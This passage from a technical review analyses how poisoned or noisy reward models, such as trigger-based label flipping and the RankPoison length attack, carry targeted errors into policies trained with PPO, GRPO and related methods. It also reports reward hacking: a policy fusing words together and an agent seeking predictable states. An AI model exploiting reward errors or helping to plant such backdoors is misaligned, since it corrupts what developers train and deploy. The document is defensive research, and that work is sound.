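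Error rates can shift even without a planted keyword. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that, without reference answers, rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. That comparison involved no reinforcement learning, but a policy that improves during training could cause a similar shift.

Lv and colleagues also tested a reward that ignored whether the answer was correct and gave credit for 40 reasoning phrases, such as "we know that", which a policy could learn to produce. Accuracy on MATH-500 reached 70.21%, almost as high as when the reward was reversed for 40% of questions, presumably because the phrases tended to accompany useful reasoning. Accuracy then declined, as the model kept reconsidering its work until it ran out of space to answer.

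### Errors that stay with one prompt

Some errors are neither random nor easy to exploit. A wrong program that passes a weak set of unit tests will pass every time, but it is usually no use for any other problem. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measured the effect of such errors in a preregistered experiment, with the main analysis fixed before the results were known.

Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B with GRPO on 250 programming problems for 400 steps, with five runs per condition. One condition used the problems' original tests, about three each, and the other used a separate set of about 105 tests per problem. Everything else was the same. Training reward was 8.37 percentage points higher with the original tests. But on 292 held-out problems, the models trained on those tests scored only 0.20 points lower, and the upper bound on that gap was 0.75 points.

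The extra reward came mostly from problems whose original tests were weak from the start. On those problems, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the larger test set, compared with 2.1% on the others. An audit of all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the larger test set confirmed that about 48% were wrong. Many of the rest failed because of faults in that test set.

Training did not make these false positives more common. They made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Zhang repeated the experiment for 800 steps with two other small models and again found no increase, although the test for one of them could easily have missed a modest one.

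One reason is that a wrong program that passes earns the same reward as a correct one, so training does not favor it over the correct one when both appear in a group. That cannot be the whole explanation, because in 11.9% of the groups with any passing program, every passing program was wrong. But these wrong programs had little in common. On the problem that produced the most confirmed errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, and Zhang found no sign of a general trick. The untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, so the weak tests seem to have rewarded existing mistakes without leading the models to a new strategy.

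Errors tied to particular prompts can do more damage when they also cause correct answers to be marked wrong. In a study by Zhu and Kang that Gupta and Joshi review, the answer key for some math questions contained the model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong and by 9.8 points when all of it was.

### What noise tolerance implies about a poisoned reward

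Noise-tolerance results suggest that occasional careless labels are a minor threat. Suppose 80% of honest labels favor the harmless response in a group of similar pairs. If annotators flip 10% of all labels at random, 74% still favor it, and the fitted score gap shrinks from about 1.4 points to 1.0. If an attacker instead flips every label in one recognizable tenth of the data, the number of flips is the same, but only 20% of the labels in that tenth favor the harmless response, and the gap there becomes −1.4.

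Experiments that redraw errors at every step also poorly represent a learned reward model, which normally gives the same response the same score each time. Even a random labeling mistake can become a lasting error once the reward model has learned it. Lv and colleagues came closer to this situation by training Qwen2.5-7B on open-ended questions with reward models of different accuracy. The policy trained with an 85%-accurate reward model had a net win rate of only 4 points against the policy from a 75%-accurate model, but 25 points against the policy from a 65%-accurate model. The less accurate reward models were less thoroughly trained versions of the best one and had not been poisoned, so their errors had no chosen target.

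A poisoned reward model can still be accurate on average. If we treat ranking errors as symmetric flips, J equals 2 × accuracy − 1. For Rando and Tramèr's 7B reward model at 5% poisoning, J is about 0.49 on ordinary prompts and −0.44 on triggered ones. If one test prompt in 100 contained the trigger, the overall J would be 0.48, almost the same as without any triggered prompts.

The leaky-test result offers little reassurance about such an attack either. A policy cannot put a trigger into a user's prompt, but the reward model favors the same kind of response whenever the trigger appears, so what the policy learns on one triggered prompt can carry over to others. A reward model can also score the target behavior above every good response, whereas an incorrect program that passes a unit test can at best tie with a correct one. A more informative check would compare the scores of responses in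 S with those of competing responses on triggered prompts, and repeat the comparison as the policy changes.

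## How does PPO pass a targeted reward error to the policy?

A reward model gives one score to a whole response, but a language model writes the response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. PPO therefore has to convert each score into a separate training signal for every token. This conversion can weaken a reward bonus on S, and some of the weakening depends on settings that developers choose for other reasons.

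### From a score to an update

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the 2020 experiment on summaries of Reddit posts and documented each step in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. In every batch, the policy wrote 512 summaries, and the reward model scored each one at the token that marks its end. A summary without that token got a fixed score of −1, so it would lose any bonus from the reward error.

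Each token also carries a KL charge. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) gives the reward for token t as

reward(t) = −β · log( π(token t) / π₀(token t) ), plus the score if t is the last token

Suppose the target behavior depends on a single token, such as the first word of a brand name. If training raises that token's probability from 0.1% to 50%, the KL penalty for writing it is β · ln(500), or 0.31 points at the β of 0.05 that Huang and colleagues used. A one-point reward bonus is about three times as large.

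In two of their runs with a 1-billion-parameter model, the policies reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85 and so incurred much larger penalties, of 2.5 and 4.25 points per summary. They still improved on the overall objective by running words together without spaces, which exploited an error in the reward model that nobody had planted. GPT-3.5 preferred these summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time.

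PPO next compares the rewards with a baseline. A value model V predicts, at each point in the response, how much reward is still to come. The surprise at token t is

δ(t) = reward(t) + V(after token t) − V(before token t)

and the advantage adds later surprises with shrinking weights:

A(t) = δ(t) + λ · δ(t+1) + λ² · δ(t+2) + …, with λ = 0.95 in Huang and colleagues' runs

This step affects two kinds of corruption differently. If every response to a triggered prompt earns the same bonus b, the value model learns to predict b from the prompt alone, and b cancels out of the difference between actual and predicted reward. Even before then, the bonus doesn't push the policy in a consistent direction, because it raises the reward of every sampled response equally.

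A bonus on S alone survives. Just before the token that decides whether the response belongs to S, a well-trained value model expects p · b from the bonus. The advantage of that token is then

(1 − p) · b if the response enters S, and −p · b if it does not

For p = 0.001 and b = 1, the advantage is 0.999 for entering S and −0.001 for staying out, so the baseline removes almost none of the bonus. Once 90% of responses enter S, the advantage of entering falls to 0.1, but the advantage of staying out is −0.9, which keeps pushing the policy toward S.

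The value model may also not detect S until the score arrives. The whole prediction error then occurs at the last token, and a token 50 places earlier receives only 0.95⁵⁰, or 8%, of it. This dilutes a bonus that depends on an early choice, such as whether to comply with or refuse a request. The dilution may not last long, because Huang and colleagues start the value model as a copy of the reward model. If the reward model is corrupted, the copy already responds to the features that earn the bonus.

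### How much does clipping slow the growth?

For each token, PPO maximizes

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) · A )

where ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy sampled it. If the advantage is positive, raising ρ above 1.2 brings no further gain. If a token's probability could rise by at most 20% per batch, going from 0.001 to 0.5 would take

ln(500) / ln(1.2) ≈ 34 batches

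Huang and colleagues trained on a million summaries, or about 1,950 batches, so 34 batches would be less than 2% of the run. A token that started with a probability of one in a million would need about 72 batches.

These figures are illustrative, not a guaranteed minimum. Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability past the limit, but a single large step can overshoot it, and updates to other tokens can move the same probability because they share parameters. The limit also applies to each token separately. If the behavior consists of three tokens with a probability of 10% each, its overall probability is again 0.001, but it could rise by 73% per batch and reach 50% in about 11 batches.

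Sampling is the tighter limit at first. If each response has probability p = 0.001 of being in S, only about 40% of batches of 512 contain one for the bonus to reinforce.

### Whitening, reward clipping and extra epochs

PPO implementations usually rescale some of these quantities to keep training stable. Advantage whitening subtracts the batch average from the advantages and divides them by their standard deviation; the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes it in its standard PPO code. The effect of the bonus then depends on its size relative to the other differences in the batch. The scores of Huang and colleagues' reward models had standard deviations of 1.4 to 1.9 points on validation data. If advantages vary about as much, a one-point bonus is half to three-quarters of a standard deviation.

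*Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) distinguishes two ways to rescale rewards. Reward whitening rescales the rewards of individual tokens, including the KL penalties, so it leaves the ratio b/β unchanged. Reward normalization rescales only the final score. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1.7, normalization shrinks a one-point bonus to 0.59, and at β = 0.05 the ratio b/β falls from 20 to about 12. With a standard deviation of 0.5, normalization doubles the bonus.

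Reward clipping caps extreme scores. Suppose the cap is 2 points and the bonus is 1. A response in S that would have scored 1.8 without the bonus scores 2 instead of 2.8, so it keeps only 0.2 of the bonus. A mediocre response that rises from 0 to 1 keeps all of it. The cap therefore stops responses with the target behavior from outscoring the best honest responses, but a bad response can still tie with them.

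Developers choose these settings for stability. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) reports tests in which only certain combinations of rescaling and clipping converged, and a weaker KL penalty led to higher rewards and a policy that moved further from the original.

Extra epochs can mean more updates on the same responses or more passes over the prompts. Huang and colleagues updated the policy four times on each batch, so a single response in S could change the policy repeatedly until clipping stopped further updates from it. More passes over the prompts produce new responses, which gives the policy more chances to produce one in S. This fits Rando and Tramèr's finding that a second PPO epoch lowered their poisoning threshold. Huang and colleagues went through their prompts more than eight times, so thresholds from one-epoch experiments may overstate how much poison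 a longer run would need.

### RankPoison: making answers longer

*RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of label flipping against PPO. The attack aimed to make the model give longer answers, which look harmless but cost more because many companies charge by the token. The paper assumed that an attacker could reverse annotators' judgments but not write any text. Its method, RankPoison, flipped 5% of the labels in a harmlessness dataset, choosing pairs in which the rejected answer was much longer than the preferred one but a clean reward model scored the two about equally. The paper compared this with flipping random pairs from all those in which the preferred answer was shorter.

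They then trained LLaMA-7B with PPO for one epoch, starting from a model fine-tuned on clean data.

| Labels | Test pairs in which the longer answer scores higher | Average answer length (tokens) | Harmful answers | Score from a clean reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41.5% | 63.1 | 7.4% | 2.54 |
| 5% flipped at random | 46.1% | 73.5 | 13.7% | 2.26 |
| 5% flipped by RankPoison | 50.2% | 85.6 | 9.9% | 2.69 |

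RankPoison made answers 36% longer than clean training did, and it mostly preserved measured safety. Harmful answers became somewhat more common, but less so than with random label flips, and the clean reward model's average score rose slightly. Without the filter for similar scores, answers grew to 116 tokens, but 16.7% of them were harmful.

The corrupted reward model no longer favored shorter answers, and it barely favored longer ones. A developer checking only its rankings would have seen it prefer the longer answer about half the time.

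In a second experiment, the attack targeted only questions beginning with "How". On these questions, random flips raised the share of pairs in which the longer answer scored higher from 33% to 59%, but the policy's answers grew only from 65 to 67 tokens. RankPoison raised the share to 65% and the length to 81 tokens. The random flips are a clear case of dilution, because the reward model switched from usually favoring shorter answers to usually favoring longer ones while the policy barely changed. A likely reason is that the share counts only which answer scores higher, whereas PPO also responds to how much higher it scores. RankPoison chose pairs with large differences in length, which may have trained the reward model to give more points for each extra token.

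Neither method worked with 1% of labels flipped, and RankPoison needed at least 3%. Training for more PPO epochs made the answers longer and less often harmful. A variant aimed at exclamation marks raised their frequency from 1.7% under clean training to 76.3%. RankPoison also worked on LLaMA-13B and on a second dataset, but on OPT-6.7B only half of the answers were longer than the clean model's.

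### Why length gets through

Responses to any prompt vary in length, so PPO can reinforce the longer ones starting with the first batch. As the average length rises, the policy also starts to produce even longer responses, which receive still higher rewards.

The formula for the optimal policy shows how little the reward model needs to favor length. If lengths follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and each extra token earns k points, the optimum shifts the average length by

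k · s² / β

With s = 20, β = 0.05 and k = 0.005, the average length rises by 40 tokens. But if two otherwise equal answers differed by 20 tokens, their rewards would differ by only 0.1 points, and the longer one would have a 52% chance of winning a comparison. Pairwise tests therefore barely detect the bias, even though many small effects in the same direction add up to a large change.

The same advantage often applies to features that the model already produces. In Hahm and colleagues' PPO experiment, the keyword "AI" appeared in 19% of responses before optimization.

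PPO can also counteract a preference for length. In Huang and colleagues' summarization runs, which were unrelated to security, reward whitening made the summaries shorter.

### Does clipping itself strengthen common behaviors?

PPO's clipping rule might change the policy even when the reward carries no information. The evidence comes from GRPO, which uses the same rule. In the experiment mentioned earlier from *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-Math-7B became better at math although a coin toss decided each reward. Before training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code, and those answers were correct more often than the rest. Training with random rewards raised that share to as much as 95.6%.

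Random advantages average zero, so without clipping the pushes on each token should cancel out. Clipping breaks this balance because, once a token's probability has risen by more than 20%, it removes further upward pushes but leaves the downward ones. A token at 85% can never reach that limit, which would be 102%, but a token at 2% reaches it at 2.4%. Shao and colleagues concluded that clipping holds back rare tokens and favors common ones. When they disabled it, accuracy did not improve on average, but individual runs varied widely, and two of their three ways of disabling clipping also cut the number of updates to an eighth.

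In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with the same main settings and reached the opposite conclusion. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens at any time, and they calculated that the ordinary training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. They attribute the gains to the strength of the starting model, because random rewards do less damage when most sampled answers are already correct.

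The runs that improved without clipping are stronger evidence against Shao and colleagues' explanation than the factor of 17, which measures only relative size, not direction. With random rewards, the ordinary signal pushes up and down equally often and mostly cancels out over many responses, while even a small correction that always favored common tokens would accumulate.

Chen and colleagues found that clipping lowers the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, and that entropy rose without clipping. Shao and colleagues found that clipping raised the average probability of the sampled tokens. Both results indicate that clipping concentrates the policy on fewer outputs, but the two teams disagree about whether this concentration causes the gain in accuracy.

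Another explanation is that Qwen had memorized benchmark problems from its earlier training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains mainly to this, and found that only accurate rewards helped consistently on a new, clean benchmark. Chen and colleagues object that a distilled Llama model also improved, while a smaller Qwen model that may have seen the problems did not. But they acknowledge that the Llama model's base and teacher models also show signs of having seen MATH-500, so the comparison doesn't rule out memorization. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) instead emphasizes which behaviors the starting model can already reach. It found that two models changed by different amounts when trained on identical responses with identical random rewards.

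### What this means for a weak bonus

If clipping does favor common behaviors, it would strengthen the effect of a weak bonus on a frequent phrase and weaken it on a rare one. This influence would probably be small compared with that of a consistent reward. When Shao and colleagues rewarded the word "python" directly, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code in more than 99% of its answers within 20 training steps, whereas random rewards raised the share much more gradually.

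Ordinary variation in scores is a larger obstacle to learning a weak bonus. If the advantages of responses in S vary for unrelated reasons with a standard deviation of s points, a bonus of b points becomes distinguishable from this noise only after about (s/b)² such responses. With s = 1.7 and b = 0.1, that is about 290. If the behavior appears in 20% of responses, three batches of 512 are enough to collect them, but if it appears in 0.1%, collecting them takes about 290,000 responses.

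Random variation can also make a common behavior spread without any bonus, as some of the unclipped runs suggest. So a single corrupted run is weak evidence that a small bonus caused an increase.

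## Does comparing responses within a group filter a reward error or magnify it?

Unlike PPO, GRPO compares each response with others to the same prompt, so any error shared equally by the whole group cancels. An error that affects only some of the responses remains, and GRPO can magnify it greatly because it also divides by the spread of the group's scores. Whether it does depends mostly on how much the scores would differ without the error.

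For each response in a group of G, GRPO computes

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Common training code adds a tiny constant, such as 0.000001, to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.

### What the comparison removes

Suppose a corrupted reward model adds one point to every response's reward whenever the prompt contains a trigger. The group mean also rises by one point and the standard deviation stays the same, so no advantage changes. PPO fully removes this bonus only after its value model learns to predict it.

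If all the scores in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the group does not change the policy. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call such a group silent. If right answers score 1, wrong answers score 0, and each answer is right with probability v, a group of G answers is silent with probability v^G + (1 − v)^G. Using the solve rates of Llama-3.1-8B on 215,608 math problems, they calculated that 44% of groups of eight would be silent.

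GRPO also limits how much a single score can affect the update. The advantages in a group of G responses sum to zero and their squares sum to at most G, so no advantage can exceed √(G − 1), which is 2.65 for a group of 8 and 7.9 for a group of 64. This limit holds however large a corrupted score is, so it removes much of the effect of the extreme errors in Kwa and colleagues' theorem.

The drawback of this limit is that a huge bonus for one response nearly erases the real differences among the other advantages in its group. As one score grows very large, its advantage approaches √(G − 1), and every other advantage approaches −1/√(G − 1), regardless of the response's quality. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, measured this on 5,000 saved groups of 16 math answers. They shifted one score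 in each group by 16 times the standard deviation of all the saved scores. In the typical group, the differences among the other 15 advantages shrank to 3.6% of their original size. Li, Tian and colleagues did not train a policy on the altered scores, so the test doesn't show how much this would slow learning.

### How a tiny bonus becomes a full-size advantage

Suppose that eight responses deserve exactly the same score, but one belongs to S and receives a bonus b. The group mean is b/8 above the common score, and the standard deviation is b√7/8, or about 0.33b. The advantages are

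response in S: (7b/8) / (b√7/8) = √7 ≈ 2.65

each other response: (−b/8) / (b√7/8) = −1/√7 ≈ −0.38

The size of the bonus cancels, so a bonus of 0.001 points produces the same advantages as a bonus of 1,000 points. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives 2.47 and −0.35 for the same case because it uses the sample standard deviation, which is slightly larger than the population standard deviation. Implementations differ in which one they use.

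The effect on training also depends on how often such a group occurs. If S is rare, with probability p, about G · p of all groups contain one response from S, and each of them contributes that response's advantage divided by G. In the two-outcome policy used earlier, the expected push toward S is therefore about

with the division: p · √(G − 1)

without the division: b · p · (1 − 1/G)

For groups of eight, the push is 2.65p with the division and 0.875 · b · p without it. The division therefore makes the push from a one-point bonus about 3 times as strong, and the push from a 0.1-point bonus about 30 times as strong. GRPO still has to sample the behavior first, but after that a weak bonus reinforces it as fast as a strong one.

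The push is very different when the clean scores vary. If their standard deviation is much larger than b, the bonus barely affects the divisor, so the push is about b · p divided by that standard deviation. The table gives the push as a multiple of p for groups of eight.

| Bonus b | No division | Division, clean scores equal | Division, clean standard deviation of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 2.65 | about 0.5 |
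| 0.1 | 0.088 | 2.65 | about 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.0088 | 2.65 | about 0.005 |

In the last column, the division weakens the bonus. The standard deviation varies from prompt to prompt. If it were the same for every group, dividing by it would only rescale the updates relative to the KL penalty. It is smallest where the clean reward scores the responses almost equally, and on those prompts even a small error that favors some responses over others determines what the policy learns.

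Dividing rewards by their standard deviation can also undermine the KL penalty. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, analyze a version of GRPO that does this but leaves the penalty unscaled. At the optimum, the odds of the rewarded behavior S grow by a factor of exp(Δ/(βσ)), where Δ is the score gap and σ is the standard deviation. If the clean scores are equal and S earns a bonus b, σ can't exceed b/2, so the factor is at least exp(2/β). At β = 0.1 this is about 485 million, however small the bonus. Under the standard objective with the same β, a bonus of 0.01 points would multiply the odds by only 1.1.

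Groups of two are a special case because dividing by the group's standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between the two scores, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out. A small bonus b added to one response's score then has its full effect when the clean scores tie and no effect when they differ by more than b.

### How often do clean scores nearly tie?

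Scores from a reward model rarely tie exactly, but responses to the same prompt can score much closer together than responses in general. In the data that Li, Tian and colleagues used, the standard deviation of the scores was 1.165 points overall but typically only about 0.165 within a group. A half-point bonus is therefore less than half the overall standard deviation but about three times the typical standard deviation within a group. If one response in a typical group of 16 received this bonus, its advantage would be about 2.3, compared with 0.4 if we divided by the overall standard deviation instead of the group's.

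Exact ties are common when an automatic checker marks answers right or wrong. Developers often add a smaller reward, for example for a certain format, and an error in that reward can make otherwise silent groups update the policy. In Bay and Yearick's calculation, 44% of groups would be silent. If the extra reward favored a feature found in 10% of both right and wrong responses, about 57% of those silent groups would contain responses both with and without the feature. A quarter of all groups would then train the policy only toward the feature.

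*Many Right Answers* compares this method with dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, as advantage whitening does in PPO. Under batch scaling, a group's total weight is proportional to its share of the batch's total reward variance. Under group scaling, every group whose scores differ has the same total weight, even if the differences are trivial. The paper concerns recommendation systems, where a small difference in reward may reflect only which users happened to respond.

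### A minor reward that took over training

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested the effect of the division by switching it off and changing nothing else. Qwen3 models did household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. They received 10 points for completing a task and nothing for failing. At each step they also predicted what they would observe next and received a further reward of 0.1 times the change in prediction accuracy since the previous step. Over a whole attempt, this extra reward could add or subtract at most 0.1 points, 1% of the reward for success.

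The table shows how often the 4-billion-parameter model completed its tasks, averaged over the last six checks during training.

| Extra reward | Division by standard deviation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 49.5% |
| Prediction accuracy | Yes | 1.0% |
| Prediction accuracy | No | 51.6% |
| None | No | 52.6% |
| Prediction accuracy | Yes, but dropping groups in which every attempt failed | 39.6% |
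| Random, with the same variance | Yes | 23.4% |

With the division, the model learned to seek out situations it could predict. Its prediction accuracy rose to 100%, it used up all 50 steps, and it almost never completed a task. When every attempt in a group failed, the attempts differed only in the extra reward and a small penalty for invalid actions, so the division turned these differences into large advantages. As successes became rarer, more groups consisted entirely of failures, which strengthened the effect.

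Reducing the coefficient from 0.1 to 0.01 did not help, as expected from the algebra. The largest advantages in all-failure groups stayed at about 7, compared with about 0.1 when Wang removed the division. Advantages could reach 7 because the training code pooled the scores from every step of the four attempts, up to 200 in all, which raises the limit from 1.73 for four scores to about 14. Training also collapsed with groups of 8 and 16 attempts.

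After one run collapsed, Wang resumed it without the division, but the model completed no tasks in any of the next 11 checks. Phasing out the extra reward prevented the collapse only when done early in training.

Random rewards with the same variance did considerable damage, but the policy did not converge on one behavior, presumably because no behavior earned the rewards reliably.

Most of the setups in the table had only one run, so the small differences among those that didn't collapse mean little. The fall to 1% is much harder to attribute to chance, since a similar collapse occurred at all three model sizes that Wang tested. The experiment shows that shrinking a flawed reward does not prevent harm when GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. It does not measure how well a poisoned reward model would work against GRPO, because the error was unintentional and the reward came at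 every step instead of once per response.

### What happens with ordinary reward models

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, explain why the division can also magnify random errors in reward-model scores. They treat each score as true quality plus noise. After the division, every prompt has a total variance of 1, and the share that comes from noise is

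noise variance / (quality variance + noise variance)

If the responses to a prompt are equally good, this share is 100%, and the update on that prompt is as strong as any other. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related lower bound on the error in the normalized update. For a given amount of reward noise, the bound is inversely proportional to the prompt's reward variance.

To test the effect of the division, Li, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 user prompts, scoring eight responses to each with a reward model. Removing the division raised the trained model's win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, and from 61.1% to 68.1% on a set of creative writing prompts. GPT-4o was the judge for both win rates. With right-or-wrong rewards for math, removing the division made little difference. These results fit the noise explanation, but the experiment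 did not measure or vary the reward model's noise.

Magnifying a targeted bonus should do more lasting harm than magnifying random noise of the same size, because the noise partly cancels out.

Image generators provide a more direct test of whether the division encourages a policy to exploit flaws in its reward. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained one without a KL penalty to render legible text. Removing the division barely lowered the legibility score, from 0.93 to 0.92, and raised a separate rating of the images' appearance from 4.67 to 4.88. That rating was 5.07 before this training, so about half of the damage remained. Another measure of image quality rose only from 8.11 to 8.32, compared with 9.70 before training. Adding a small KL penalty as well brought both image-quality scores slightly above the original model's, but legibility fell to 0.86.

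*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) likewise attributes overestimated advantages to the division. It changes the divisor and also suggests leaving out prompts whose images receive nearly the same score.

### What Dr. GRPO and DAPO change

Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") still subtracts the group mean but no longer divides by the group's standard deviation or corrects for response length. DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization) keeps the division by standard deviation. It discards groups whose responses all receive the same reward and samples replacements to fill the batch. Egashira and colleagues used DAPO in their experiments with trigger words.

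Bay and Yearick describe all three methods in terms of one number. If k of the G responses earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the standard deviation of the rewards is

s = √( k · (G − k) ) / G

Let Δ be the parameter change that favors the rewarded responses over the unrewarded ones. For each prompt, the update is

GRPO: s · Δ

Dr. GRPO: s² · Δ

DAPO: s · Δ, after discarding groups with s = 0

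The size of the update is proportional to s² before dividing by s and to s afterward, so it still depends on s. The division gives relatively more weight to groups in which few or nearly all responses earn the reward.

Suppose a corrupted reward adds a bonus b to k responses in a group of eight whose clean scores tie. When k = 1, GRPO's update has a strength of 0.33 and Dr. GRPO's has a strength of 0.11 · b. When k = 4, the strengths are 0.5 and 0.25 · b. Dr. GRPO's update, unlike GRPO's, is proportional to the bonus, so a bonus of 0.1 points produces an update a tenth as strong as a bonus of one point. Dr. GRPO also gives relatively less weight to groups where only one response earns the bonus, which are the groups through which a rare behavior first spreads.

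Bay and Yearick simulated this difference with 6,000 prompts, each represented by a single adjustable probability of success. After 150 steps with groups of eight, GRPO had raised the average success rate on the hardest quarter of the prompts to 0.99, compared with 0.88 for Dr. GRPO. This helps when success means solving a hard problem. But the simulation would be the same if success meant producing a rare response in S, so GRPO also reinforces a rare corrupted behavior more than Dr. GRPO does.

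Dr. GRPO does not remove the error. A response in S still has a positive advantage, and with enough training the policy approaches the optimum for the corrupted reward. The method mainly prevents weak preferences from affecting training as much as strong ones. Its advantages also depend more simply on the scores, so *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) can calculate exactly how robust an advantage's sign is for Dr. GRPO but only approximately for GRPO.

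DAPO's effect depends on whether it identifies silent groups by correctness or by total reward. If it uses correctness alone, it discards a group of eight wrong answers even when one of them earned a small bonus for something else. Wang's rule of dropping all-failure groups worked this way and prevented the collapse, although success stayed about 10 points below the baseline. If DAPO uses total reward, the bonus makes the scores unequal and the group stays in. Discarding silent groups then concentrates the corruption. When 44% of groups are silent, replacing them makes every other kind of group about 1.8 times as common in the batch, including those where only the bonus distinguishes one response from the rest.

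### Corrections designed for random noise

El Mansouri and colleagues' method first estimates how often the checker accepts wrong answers (f) and rejects correct ones (m). It then replaces each reward r with

(r − f) / J, where J = 1 − f − m

Subtracting f from the reward and dividing by J recovers the true reward on average if the errors are random. This correction has no effect in ordinary GRPO, because subtracting the mean cancels f and dividing by the standard deviation cancels J. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore either use Dr. GRPO or divide by an estimate of the noise-free standard deviation.

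The correction usually helped when Dr. GRPO was used with artificial noise. On grade-school math problems, with f = 0.3 and m = 0.4, it raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy from 62.2% to 68.3%, compared with 74.3% without noise. Llama-3.2-1B gained 4.5 points with one real reward model and 6.7 with another.

The evidence for the GRPO version is weaker. It gained 2.7 and 2.8 points with two real reward models. But El Mansouri and colleagues also tested the correction with the ordinary division kept in place. By their algebra the correction should have had no effect there, yet accuracy fell by 3.7 points with one reward model. If that drop reflects chance differences between runs, the gains could too.

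The correction can magnify a targeted error. In Dr. GRPO it only multiplies every advantage by 1/J, because the subtraction of f cancels. For Rando and Tramèr's poisoned reward model, the earlier estimate of J was 0.48 overall but −0.44 on prompts with the trigger. Dividing by 0.48 would roughly double all the advantages, including those that favor harmful replies to triggered prompts. Dividing by −0.44 on the triggered prompts would reverse the error, but the developer would need to know the trigger. El Mansouri and colleagues use a single pair of error rates for all prompts and leave separate rates to future work.

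The GRPO version can also magnify a single false positive. In a group of eight where the checker accepts one answer, with f = 0.1 and m = 0.2, the corrected formula gives that answer an advantage of about 4.9. Ordinary GRPO with the same sample standard deviation gives it 2.5. Under the correction, most of the variation in the group counts as noise, so the divisor is smaller, but the accepted answer still counts as evidence of success.

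Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting*, draw the opposite conclusion from such groups. They assume that each right-or-wrong reward flips with probability e, and they weight each group by how closely its observed rewards should match the true ones. If the share of rewarded responses is no higher than e, the group gets no weight. With e = 0.15, the weights for a group of eight are:

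| Rewarded responses | Weight |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.70 |

The weights are symmetric, so seven rewarded responses also get zero weight. When Shen and colleagues flipped 20% of the rewards at random, GRPO learned almost nothing in the first 100 steps, while their method kept improving.

This weighting would hinder the learning of a rare targeted behavior on prompts where all the clean rewards are zero. If p = 0.001, only about one group in 36,000 contains the two or more responses from S needed to get any weight. The weighting also prevents the policy from learning from a single correct answer to a hard problem. The protection disappears once the behavior is common, or when it occurs alongside correct answers. For example, a group with three correct answers and one wrongly rewarded response in S has four rewarded responses, which gives it the highest possible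 weight.

Another approach, used in *MC-GRPO* (2026), resists outliers by subtracting the group's median instead of its mean and dividing by the median distance from that median instead of the standard deviation. This prevents a single high score from lowering the advantages of the other responses, but it also removes the limit of √(G − 1) on advantages. Suppose the clean scores have a standard deviation of 0.01 and one response earns a bonus of 0.1. The median distance is about 0.007, so the response in S gets an advantage of about 15, whereas ordinary GRPO would keep it below 3. If the clean scores tie exactly, the median distance is zero, and only the tiny constant in the formula keeps the advantage finite.

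Li, Tian and colleagues found that a robust center alone also did little for the honest responses. In their test with one extreme score, it preserved only 3.5% of the differences among the other advantages, about the same as ordinary GRPO. Their full method also compresses large deviations before calculating the spread:

compressed deviation = u / √( 1 + (u/κ)² )

Here u is a score's distance from the robust center, and κ, which they set to 1, is the limit that the result's size can approach. This preserved 52% of the differences. In separate training runs on math problems without planted errors, this part of the method raised average accuracy by one point.

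The compression leaves small deviations almost unchanged, so it offers little protection against a small bonus. If one of eight otherwise equal responses earns an extra 0.1 points, its advantage is still between 2.6 and 2.8, depending on how the method calculates the center. Li, Tian and colleagues set the formula's minimum divisor to 0.001. Raising it to 0.5 would reduce the advantage to between 0.17 and 0.20, but the model would also learn more slowly from genuine differences of the same size.

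## How directly does best-of-n selection express a corrupted score?

Best-of-n has no learning stage, because the user receives whichever of the n responses scores highest. Liu and colleagues describe the reward model in this role as a reranker instead of a training objective. By contrast, PPO and GRPO turn scores into many small updates, and a reward error can lose its effect in the process.

Best-of-n selection uses the reward model to score the responses to every prompt a user sends, so a corrupted score takes effect from the first prompt. An attacker who relies on a trigger in the prompt doesn't need developers to train the language model on prompts containing it. Selection also depends only on the order of the scores, so a bonus of 0.01 points has the same effect as a bonus of 10 points if both put the same response first. To remove the corruption, the developer only has to replace the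 reward model, because selection doesn't change the language model.

### The selection formula

If responses in S always outscore the rest, the user receives one whenever the sample contains at least one, which happens with probability

q = 1 − (1 − p)^n

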